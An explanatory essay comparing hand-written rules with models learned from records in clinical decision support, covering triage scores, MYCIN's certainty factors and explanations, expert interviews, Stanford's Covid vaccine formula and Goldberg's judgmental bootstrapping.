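# Explicit guidance and learning from observation in AI decision support: safety and accountability compared

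## Two ways to give a decision-support tool its behaviour

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking, alert or forecast to help them make a decision. Hospitals use such tools to suggest diagnoses, catch prescribing errors and sort patients by urgency. Insurers and welfare agencies use them to help assess claims. Because a person still makes the decision, software that proposes an insulin dose to a nurse is decision support, while a pump that changes the dose by itself is an autonomous device.

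Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020), in *What does it mean to provide decision support*, define decision support as helping someone to decide better, whether through a clearer view of the stakes, a closer look at the data or a more careful use of theory. They explain that this is delicate in medicine because the physician who receives the help is already an expert and the public holds the physician responsible for the decision. In practice, a nurse who accepts every suggestion has handed the decision to the tool, even if the manual describes it as support.

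Builders can give a tool its behaviour in two ways. With explicit guidance, people write rules, guidelines, instructions or principles, in words or code, that state how the tool should behave. With learning from observation, a program fits the tool's behaviour to records of what people did or what happened afterwards, without anyone stating the rule.

Both methods are decades old. According to Richard and colleagues, researchers from the 1950s to the 1970s tried to make computers diagnose the way physicians do. Systems of the 1980s such as INTERNIST-1 prompted the physician for symptoms and returned suggestions, and in the early 1990s most research turned to methods that learn from examples, such as neural networks. In 2000, the US Institute of Medicine report *To Err Is Human* estimated that preventable medical errors caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year. Governments responded with better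 clinical guidelines and more decision support, including tools that follow those guidelines. Meanwhile, electronic records accumulated faster than anyone could read them, providing data for machine learning.

### The same nurse, asked and watched

Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, sorting them by how soon they need care. Suppose a hospital wants a tool that suggests a triage level, from 1 (resuscitate now) to 5 (not urgent), and has one very good triage nurse whose judgement it can base the tool on.

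One option is to ask. The nurse says: if the heart rate is higher than the systolic blood pressure, make it level 2. A programmer types that in, and from then on the tool suggests level 2 for every patient who fits the condition. Anyone can read the rule, ask the nurse where it came from and change it. (Getting experts to state rules this clearly takes some technique.)

The other option is for the tool to learn from the nurse's past decisions. The hospital gives a program the records of ten thousand patients the nurse has triaged, each listing the patient's age, sex, pulse, blood pressure, pain score and the level the nurse chose. The program adjusts a model's numerical weights until the model's answers match the nurse's as closely as possible. Nobody asks the nurse to explain these choices, and the finished model may reflect habits the nurse never thought to mention, such as moving very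 old patients up a level. It may equally reflect a tendency to take women's pain less seriously, and neither habit would be stated explicitly in the model.

Real hospitals use written rules much like the nurse's. Many wards use the modified early warning score, which turns vital signs into points. For example, a heart rate between 111 and 129 adds two points, and a total above four marks a patient as high risk. *When Nurses Worry*, an analysis of nurses' intuition, describes a similar Australian chart on which a score of three may prompt a nurse to recheck the vital signs within an hour, and a score of eight requires an emergency team.

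### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

If the nurse could state everything, the choice between asking and watching would depend mostly on cost. The usual reason to doubt that the nurse can is tacit knowledge, meaning what an expert can do but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist stays upright without knowing how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, yet any description they could give would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use that knowledge until they have practised applying it at the bedside.

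Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole and relies on the parts. A diagnostician attends to the disease and relies on dozens of small signs without focusing on any one of them. Switching attention to the signs disrupts the diagnosis. This suggests why an expert who has to state a rule on demand may state a poor one.

Polanyi accepted that study can make part of a skill explicit. Motion studies, for example, can identify some of the movements involved. He thought such studies were always incomplete, because the learner still has to find the knack of combining those movements. So tacit knowledge comes in degrees, and a good interviewer can put some of it into words. Polanyi's argument also doesn't automatically favour machine learning, because a model can learn only from what the records contain. If the nurse reacts to a grey face but the record has no field for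 skin colour, the model can't learn that reaction directly. A hunch about a patient also lacks the visible proof of skill that the cyclist gives by staying upright.

Some evidence suggests that written triage systems leave out useful information. In *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality*, Iversen, Forberg and colleagues (2015) followed 6,383 admissions to a Danish emergency department. A trained nurse sorted the patients into four colours using the department's written system. Separately, a phlebotomist (someone who draws blood) looked at each patient, noted the main complaint and picked one of the same four colours. The researchers compared the two methods by the area under the curve. Here that is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died within 30 days had a more urgent colour than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting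 as half. Guessing scores 0.5, the written system scored 0.62 and the phlebotomist's quick look scored 0.73.

This striking result comes from one hospital and was reported in a conference abstract, and it needs cautious interpretation. Death within a month is a poor measure of urgency, because a patient with a severe allergic reaction needs a doctor at once but may be home the next day. The observers were also inexperienced, so the study provides little evidence about expert intuition. It does support the claim that a glance at a patient gave information about the risk of death that the written system missed.

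Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, used how often nurses record observations as an indirect measure of their concern. Nurses often struggle to justify a concern that does not yet show in the vital signs, but they may record observations more often when they are worried. Using intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals, the researchers tried to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. They scored each method by F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of emergencies caught. The written early warning score reached 0.16, charting frequency alone 0.19, and a model with both 0.25, so each source evidently contained information that the other lacked. Even the combined model caught only 28% of the emergencies, and about three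 in four of its alarms were false. Charting frequency is also a crude measure of concern, since nurses chart more when a doctor orders hourly checks.

### Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

"Learning from observation" covers two practices. A tool can learn to copy experts' decisions, or it can learn to predict what happens to the people those decisions are about.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, built models to copy staff decisions, using 133,198 visits to a Korean university hospital. The models received what staff could measure on arrival and were trained to predict the level that the triage nurse or emergency physician had assigned. The preferred model matched that level exactly 61.0% of the time and came within one level 91.6% of the time. The second figure is only slightly better than the roughly 89.5% that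 would result from assigning level 3 to every patient, since staff had put 52.2% of patients at level 3 and another 37.3% at level 2 or 4.

The paper's definition of an error matters more, because it takes the staff's decision as correct. In 21.7% of cases the model chose a less urgent level than the staff had, and the paper treats these as under-triage, the dangerous kind of mistake. But if the nurse had overrated the patient's urgency, the model may have been right. And if the nurse and the model both missed a heart attack, the case counts as a success. Song and colleagues cite findings that triage staff often agree with one another only moderately. A model fitted to many such judgments may well be more consistent than any one nurse, but the fitting cannot correct a mistake that the nurses share.

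Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool that predicts outcomes instead. It uses data collected on arrival to estimate the patient's risk of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. Thresholds convert those risks into a suggested urgency level, which the nurse may accept or ignore. After three US emergency departments introduced the tool, the share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison and measure patient flow, not whether the levels were right. Some of the authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher.

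Such a tool could in principle flag patients whom nurses routinely underrate, because it is trained to predict outcomes rather than the nurse's opinion. But some outcomes, unlike death, are themselves decisions. A doctor decides whether to admit a patient to intensive care, so a tool that predicts admission is partly copying doctors.

Outcomes also depend on treatment, which can make an accurate tool harmful. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who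 would have benefited lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model forecast.

In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, treated or not. The other half have fast tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but 20% without. If the centre used to treat everyone, overall survival falls from 55% to 45% once it follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours. The model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the tool was doing better. Conversely, if a tool directs effective treatment to high-risk patients, more of them survive and its forecasts can look worse.

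Sometimes the outcome data a builder needs do not exist. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) examines a more serious case, patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors see no hope of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, so nobody can know whether the doctors were right. This happened with 1,650 of the 2,676 patients in the study.

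The researchers built ten models, each with a different plausible way of handling the unknown outcomes of patients whose life support had been withdrawn. One model left those patients out, another assumed that every withdrawal was correct, and others used ratings from a panel of 38 specialists. The models were almost equally accurate on patients with known outcomes, with AUCs from 0.921 to 0.927, but their predictions for the patients whose life support had been withdrawn differed widely. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawal. The share of these patients at or below it ranged from 0.6% under one model to 52.0% under the model that assumed every withdrawal was correct, which in effect treated the doctors' decisions as outcomes. Accuracy tests on the known cases could not have shown which of the ten models to trust.

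Even complete records would not reliably show which decisions were good. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on ways of judging decisions, points out that a good decision can differ from a good outcome because outcomes depend partly on luck. An answer key made by experts avoids that problem, but it is expensive and varies with the experts chosen. The authors faced this problem in their own work on insurance claims, where no key existed.

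### Three kinds of tool

A rule-based tool, such as the early warning score, bases its recommendations on conditions and conclusions that people wrote. Challen (2019) writes in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* that such rules are written by experts and come from a known source, ideally medical evidence.

A learned model, such as the Korean triage model, gets its internal weights from fitting data. Its behaviour depends on the cases in that data, and its accuracy can drop when new patients differ from those cases in age, stage of disease or even the make of scanner that took their images. This is called distribution shift. It affects rules too, since a rule for adults can fail on children, but someone reading the rule has a better chance of spotting the problem in advance.

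A language-model assistant draws on both sources. Developers train the underlying model on large amounts of text and usually on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of what an expert or a well-behaved assistant did in a given situation. A hospital can then give the assistant a plain-language triage guideline and a few past cases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of language models in emergency triage, found that they substantially outperformed conventional machine learning and that supplying relevant past cases helped. The models also tended to avoid assigning the most urgent level, and they had picked up demographic preferences from their training, so written instructions are only part of what shapes an assistant's answer.

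Many tools fall into both categories. The triage tool in the three US departments learned its risk estimates from data, but it uses fixed thresholds, which are rules, to turn those estimates into triage levels.

### Four questions for comparing the methods

Anyone choosing between explicit guidance and learning from observation, or judging someone else's choice, needs to ask how often the tool is right, whether people can find and correct its errors, whether the person using it can tell when to overrule it, and who is accountable for any harm.

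Accuracy is the easiest property to measure, but the results can mislead. Challen cites a skin-disease classifier that outperformed clinicians overall on test cases but missed more malignant disease than they did. The two approaches also differ in how faults are corrected. Somebody can edit a faulty rule directly, whereas a faulty learned model usually needs new data or retraining, and its owners may not know which data caused the fault.

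Whether users overrule a tool depends on them as much as on the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, and Challen points to an experiment in which a rule-based computer's wrong interpretations swayed clinicians reading electrocardiograms. Readable rules do little to help a clinician who sees only the conclusion. A slower danger is that people who train with decision support may never learn to work without it, and they would need that skill to catch its mistakes.

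Accountability means that some identifiable party has a duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. Challen notes that people generally assume the clinician will step in and take responsibility when a tool errs. He doubts that this can last once a tool outperforms the person supervising it, and suggests that such a system would need insurance against its own errors, as clinicians have. Accountability also depends on how the tool was built. A written rule has an author whom a patient's lawyer can question, whereas a learned model comes from a developer, a hospital that supplied the records and perhaps hundreds of clinicians whose choices went into them, none of whom ever stated what the tool should do.

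## Turning expert advice into rules

The triage nurse's rule about heart rate and blood pressure could be typed in as stated. But a useful tool may need hundreds of rules, and most experts have never had to phrase their knowledge that way. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers worked out a procedure for helping experts do this while they were building MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating serious infections. MYCIN grew to about 500 rules, and its builders left an unusually frank record of the work, including their arguments with one another.

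### From interview to rule

The procedure needs two people, an expert and a knowledge engineer. The engineer learns enough medicine to ask sensible questions, then translates the expert's answers into a form the program can use. *Knowledge Engineering*, the MYCIN team's account of this work, describes the beginning as the hardest part. The two people have to agree on the relevant concepts, and the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably too imprecise for a program.

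Textbooks, journal articles and guidelines can supply rules too, but someone still has to choose which experts to ask and decide what to do when they differ. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) wanted one agreed protocol for open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, which stops the most senior surgeon from settling every question before the others have spoken. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the corrected versions and sent the result to all six for further revision.

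An interviewer can ask experts how they decide, but having them think aloud as they decide gets closer to the decision itself. In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) gave 20 general practitioners (GPs) six written cases, each revealed a little at a time. The doctors thought aloud until they decided whether to prescribe a drug, and the researchers coded each remark by the fact it concerned and whether it favoured the drug. Cognitive task analysis is more thorough. The interviewer takes the expert through the whole task, sometimes with a video of the expert doing it, and asks about every step, every decision and the conditions that would have led to a different choice.

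Those conditions become the "if" part of a rule. Van Melle prints a typical rule, number 36, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Under this rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory stain result), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), then there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

*Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a 1974 session in which a user entered a similar rule in near-English. The program translated the sentences into code, then translated the code back into English and printed it for approval. It had split "gram negative rod" into two conditions, one for the stain and one for the shape. Reading a rule back catches misunderstandings but doesn't show whether the rule is true. Language models can now draft rules from the text of a guideline, and those drafts need the same check because a rule with a missing exception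 looks as tidy as a correct one.

The MYCIN engineer tested each change by rerunning old cases. If the program now handled one badly, the engineer and the expert discussed it and revised the rules. Otherwise the expert tried new cases until something went wrong, and the cycle began again. They stopped when a substantial number of cases had passed. The team eventually built a library of test cases that ran overnight and recorded all the advice a change had altered.

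Later software from the same group also compared each new rule with existing rules on the same subject. It flagged pairs with identical conditions and conflicting conclusions. It also flagged pairs in which one rule was a more specific version of the other, since both would apply to the same patient and could count the same evidence twice. The expert still had to decide which rule to keep.

Van Melle presents each rule as a separate piece of knowledge that someone can add, delete or change without drastically affecting the rest. That makes maintenance much easier, but *Knowledge Engineering* reports that the rules were less independent than the team had assumed. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide how strong a new one should be, and sometimes needed to understand how the program would use it. Maintenance also never ends, because treatments change and a rule can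 stop working unnoticed when a hospital changes a drug code.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

MYCIN's experts rarely thought that one finding proved anything. They preferred phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to", according to the team's account, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The team therefore gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

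If a patient's results fully satisfy rule 36, the program assigns *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.6. If any conditions are uncertain, the program multiplies the certainty of the least certain one by 0.6. For example, if the shape has a certainty of 0.8 and the other two conditions are certain, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Two rules often support the same conclusion. When their certainty factors, a and b, were both positive, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 - a). For example, if one rule gives 0.6 and another gives 0.4, the first leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty and the second closes four tenths of that gap, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can't exceed 1.

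The combined value can get close to 1 quickly. Ten rules worth 0.2 each combine to give 0.89. That may be reasonable if the ten findings are independent, but it is far too high if they are all signs of the same underlying fact.

Contrary evidence caused a worse problem. MYCIN originally totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might produce 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. The program treated any conclusion below 0.2 as unknown, so one opposing rule could cancel any amount of support. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two numbers, which in this example gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the theory was still shaky, because the original definition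 of a certainty factor was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

These faults seem to have done little damage in practice. In 1979 two members of the group, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases while rounding the rules' numbers more and more coarsely. When every positive number was rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three. One antibiotic often covers several organisms, so the treatment can be right even when the diagnosis is vague. Errors in the numbers would matter more in a tool that had to name the single most likely disease.

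A harder problem is that certainty factors mixed probability with caution. MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, partly because it often kills patients and resists most common antibiotics. Those dangers are a good reason to treat for it, but they aren't evidence that the patient has it. Someone who looked up the rule would see a single number and couldn't tell how much of it reflected medical evidence and how much reflected fear of a bad outcome.

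The team argued about these numbers by email. In 1976 team member Jan Aikins warned that infection specialists elsewhere would probably disagree with Stanford's values, and that defining them rigorously would invite the disagreement. Writing the numbers down arguably helps accountability, since critics can see what they are disagreeing with.

### Asking the program why

A physician using MYCIN answered about fifty questions about the patient and could type WHY instead of answering any of them. In van Melle's example, the program asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. When the physician typed WHY, it printed the rule it was trying to apply. The sample was blood and the organism was gram-positive, so under this rule added penicillinase would be weak evidence (0.4) that the organism was a contaminant and not the cause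 of the illness.

Typing WHY again gave the reason one level up, which was that knowing whether the organism was a contaminant would help establish whether it was causing significant disease. A third WHY showed that the program needed to establish this to decide which organisms needed treatment. The command HOW went back down, from a conclusion to the rules behind it. When the user asked how the program had identified an organism, it cited rule 84, which it had used to conclude with a strength of 0.29 that the organism was a group A streptococcus.

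This worked because the program could search its own rules for the ones that led to a given conclusion. The reasons it printed were the steps it had actually used, so an expert could trace a bad recommendation to a particular rule and change that rule.

But the explanation in the penicillinase exchange ended at the rule, without telling the physician what the enzyme had to do with contamination. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a later analysis of MYCIN, argues that such rules condense a deeper understanding of disease, which alone can justify them. The expert who wrote the rule presumably had this understanding, but the program didn't store it. A physician who doubted a rule therefore had to ask its author or work out the reasoning again.

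### A blind test against specialists

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program's prescriptions with people's. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, and one each from a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had originally treated the patient.

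Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written each one, or that a computer was involved. This precaution mattered because Victor Yu, the study's first author, had developed the meningitis rules.

The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty members averaged 55.5%, with the best at 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, while two of the five faculty members each missed one.

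MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to rank the prescribers closely. Still, the result shows that a few hundred written rules could perform about as well as specialists on a narrow problem. The test used clinical summaries prepared in advance, so it didn't measure how well the program would do if a hurried doctor described the patient badly. Experts rejected more than a third of even the top-rated prescriptions, which shows how much they disagreed with one another. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program and whether it would improve patient care.

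### Steps that experts leave out

MYCIN's builders had years to get knowledge from their experts. A single interview recovers much less, and researchers in surgical education have measured how much it recovers.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers as they taught a colonoscopy to junior residents. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure from memory and then completed a cognitive task analysis. The researchers used those interviews to write a checklist of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions, then checked how many of these steps and decisions the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

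The three surgeons explained how to perform 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps. They mentioned 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions, such as how hard one can push the instrument without causing harm. The usual explanation is that long practice makes a skill automatic, so the expert no longer has conscious access to its parts. This fits Polanyi's account of skilled people relying on details they don't focus on.

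The percentages depend on the checklist, which came from the same three surgeons and a single interviewer. The surgeons left out more than the percentages indicate if the interviews also missed steps, and less if some of the "essential" steps were optional. The analysis also took about 30 hours for this one procedure, and Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise captured.

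Asking experts structured questions recovers some of what they leave out. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy omitted 73% of the decisions on average. They gave 44% of the steps on a reference list when interviewers asked them to describe the procedure unaided, and 66% when asked structured questions. The average expert still left out a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview several experts.

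Writing down the missing steps seems to help. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to learn the cricothyrotomy either from the six surgeons' merged protocol or in the traditional way. On a practice model, the protocol group averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the traditional group averaged 15.14. The comparison probably overstates the protocol's benefit, since the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the protocol and one of the interviewed surgeons taught the protocol group. The groups did not differ significantly on a separate knowledge test.

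### Factors that experts think they use

Nobody can watch a doctor weigh a dozen facts about a patient, as they could watch surgical steps on camera, and the doctor may describe the reasoning wrongly.

Evans, Harries and colleagues, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, tested this in 1993 with 35 GPs around Plymouth, England. Each doctor rated how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. The patient descriptions varied 13 facts, such as age, smoking and diabetes, almost independently, so the researchers could use statistical regression to estimate how much each fact had influenced each doctor. They then asked the doctors to rate each fact's influence themselves, from 0 to 10.

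| Fact about the patient | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose answers showed a significant effect in that direction (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they ignored a fact, but their claims to have used one were unreliable. Part of the gap between reported and detected use is statistical, because a small but real influence can fail to reach significance in 130 cases. That could hardly explain the whole difference between 31 doctors and 7.

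*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) offers a possible reason. Thirty GPs chose which facts to look at before making similar decisions. Their ratings of each fact's influence resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their answers. Perhaps people remember what they paid attention to and assume it counted. An engineer who asks an expert what matters may then get a list that includes facts the expert looked at but didn't use.

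The engineer may still have good reason to use what experts say, even when it differs from what they do. All three neglected facts in the table raise the risk of heart disease. A rule based on the doctors' stated policy would have taken these facts into account, while a model fitted to their decisions would have given them little weight. Evans and colleagues thought the doctors understood the risks but couldn't combine so many in their heads, and recommended clear guidelines backed by tools for assessing risk. Most of the doctors said they had no written protocol for these decisions or didn't follow the one they had.

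Smoking raised a different problem. Nineteen doctors said they would be less likely to prescribe to a smoker, and eleven said more likely. Some of the first group thought the drug would be wasted, some wanted to withhold it until the patient quit, and some asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. Backlund and colleagues found the same split a decade later. An engineer who averaged these views would get a rule close to "ignore smoking", a view few of the doctors held. Whether to treat smokers differently is partly an ethical question, so someone with the authority to set policy has to answer it before anyone writes the rule.

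Difficulties like these pushed some researchers towards learning from examples. In 1986, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues wrote in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application* that experts are better at supplying good examples of their decisions than at stating rules. They cited early evidence, including an experiment on soybean disease, that learned rules could do better than experts' own.

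### Stanford's vaccine formula

A rule can also be clear but wrong. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which staff would get the first 5,000 doses of a Covid-19 vaccine. Michigan Public (2020) reported that only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the list, although many of them regularly treated Covid patients. According to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), higher-ranking doctors at lower risk of catching the virus from patients got priority over them.

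The "algorithm" that Stanford officials blamed was a rules-based formula, not a learned model. STAT's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) describes how it took account of an employee's age, variables about their job and public health guidance. BigDATAwire (2020) reported that the formula weighted these factors to give each person a "Vaccination Sequence Score". The journalist Karen Hao, who had covered the story, told Marketplace that the formula was not very complex.

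Each factor is sensible, since older people are more likely to die of Covid and some jobs carry more exposure, but adding them up can produce a bad ranking. In an invented example, age and exposure are each worth up to one point. A 68-year-old who works from home gets 1.0 for age and 0.1 for exposure, a total of 1.1. A 29-year-old in the emergency department gets 0.1 and 0.9, a total of 1.0, and ranks lower. One critic in Government Technology complained of this sort of result, with a 68-year-old radiologist at home ahead of 29-year-olds who worked in the emergency department every day. A rule placing all staff who see patients ahead of those who don't would have prevented it, whatever the weights.

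People found the fault quickly. The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on the night of Thursday 17 December. On Friday the residents protested, Stanford apologised, and one of its directors told the crowd that the algorithm "clearly didn't work". By Monday 21 December, STAT was reporting what the formula counted. It drew on *MIT Technology Review*, which had obtained a diagram of the formula.

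It helped that the formula was short enough to explain in a news story. It probably helped just as much that the people it had failed were doctors at one institution who could compare notes and embarrass their employer. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used a simple written calculation, but it sent welfare recipients incorrect debt notices for years.

Stanford could have caught the error even earlier by following MYCIN's procedure. Sorting the staff list by score and counting the residents near the top would have exposed the problem before anyone received a dose. Talking to the people concerned might also have exposed it. In the Stanford Daily article *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, one resident said that residents, senior doctors and department chairs had no part in the decision. Stanford then dropped the formula and gave more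 doses to front-line residents.

### Copying experts or starting from theory

If experts omit steps and misjudge their own reasoning, perhaps a safe tool shouldn't imitate them. In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) asked whether builders should simulate experts or rely on formal theories of decision-making. Such systems were then spreading through medicine and industry, and he worried about catastrophic errors, especially ones whose causes nobody could establish afterwards.

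The case against simulation is that people handle probabilities badly, hold inconsistent preferences and forget things under pressure. Classical decision theory avoids those faults by listing the possible actions, estimating the probability and value of each outcome, and picking the action with the highest expected value.

Fox thought this theory left out much of what makes experts valuable. Someone must first notice that a decision is needed, work out what kind it is and think of the options. Good experts do this well, and they know when to make an exception to a general rule. A formula that picks the best option from a list can't help when the right option isn't on it. Fox therefore wanted a broader theory that would explain what good decision-makers do and improve on it. He also set two requirements for responsibility. People must be able to establish the reasons for an error after it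 happens, and a skilled supervisor must be able to override the system where practical.

His article is an editorial with no experiment, but the Plymouth results fit its argument fairly well. Those doctors could name the relevant risks but were poor at combining them. This suggests asking experts which facts matter and when a rule should not apply, and using medical evidence, where it exists, to decide how much each fact counts.

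The MYCIN team had faced Fox's question years earlier. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who served on the thesis committee of MYCIN's main developer, pressed the group on whether they were modelling how physicians think or how they ought to think. They answered that they were doing neither and just wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could understand. That aim was enough for ten cases of meningitis, but it helped less when two experts wanted different numbers in the same rule, because the team had neither a record of practice nor a theory to settle which number was right.

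## Learning from what experts do

Learning from observation avoids arguments like the one over MYCIN's numbers because experts don't have to supply the numbers. The builders record what experts decide, and a program finds the numbers that best reproduce those decisions. This saves hours of interviews, but the builders still have to choose whom to record, what to record and how to check the result, and most of the method's failures begin with those choices.

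### From records to a model

Experts who do the same job often do it differently. Schedulers in hospitals and factories rely on strategies and rules of thumb built up over years, as Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*. A program that pools their decisions can learn a compromise that none of them would accept. For example, one nurse in charge of a ward may keep a room free for emergencies, while another fills every room to clear the waiting area. A model fitted to both may keep a room free about half the time, for no reason that either nurse would recognise. Paleja and colleagues' method therefore estimates each person's style from that person's own decisions. Builders can also record only the best experts, if they can tell who those are.

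Each record should hold the situation as the expert found it, the options open at the time and the one the expert chose. If a laboratory result arrived an hour after a nurse's decision, for example, a record that includes it gives the model information it won't have when it is used, and any test on such records will overstate the tool's accuracy.

The builders then pick a type of model, such as a weighted sum, a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) or a neural network, and fit it to the records. Finally, they test it on cases they didn't use for fitting, which measures only how well it agrees with the experts. The test needs new cases because a flexible model can do well on old ones by memorising their quirks, without learning anything general.

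### A formula that outperforms its own expert

The simplest version of the method is judgmental bootstrapping, which fits a weighted sum to one person's judgements and then uses the sum in place of the person. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.) The sum often does better than the person, even though it was fitted only to that person's judgements.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed this with data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic.

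For each psychologist, he calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the formulas' and the psychologists' ratings with the diagnoses. Of the 29 formulas, 25 (86%) did better than the psychologists they copied.

| Source of the rating | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
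| Most accurate formula copied from a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. A formula fitted to hundreds of ratings averages out the variation and keeps the person's usual way of weighing the evidence.

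An equation from earlier research on judgement makes this precise. If r is a person's accuracy, then

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, and Rₛ measures how closely the person's ratings follow any weighted sum. G measures how well the person's usual weighting agrees with the best one. C measures how much the person gets right when they depart from their usual weighting, such as by spotting a telling combination of scores. Copying the person with a formula sets Rₛ to 1 and removes the part that depends on C, so the formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ.

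For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, and their product, 0.31, is the formula's accuracy. Multiplying by the psychologist's Rₛ of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the term with C adds about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured (averages over 29 people don't multiply exactly). So the formula lost about 0.05 by leaving out the psychologist's real insight and gained about 0.07 by being consistent. An expert whose exceptions to the rule are unusually good could easily beat the formula.

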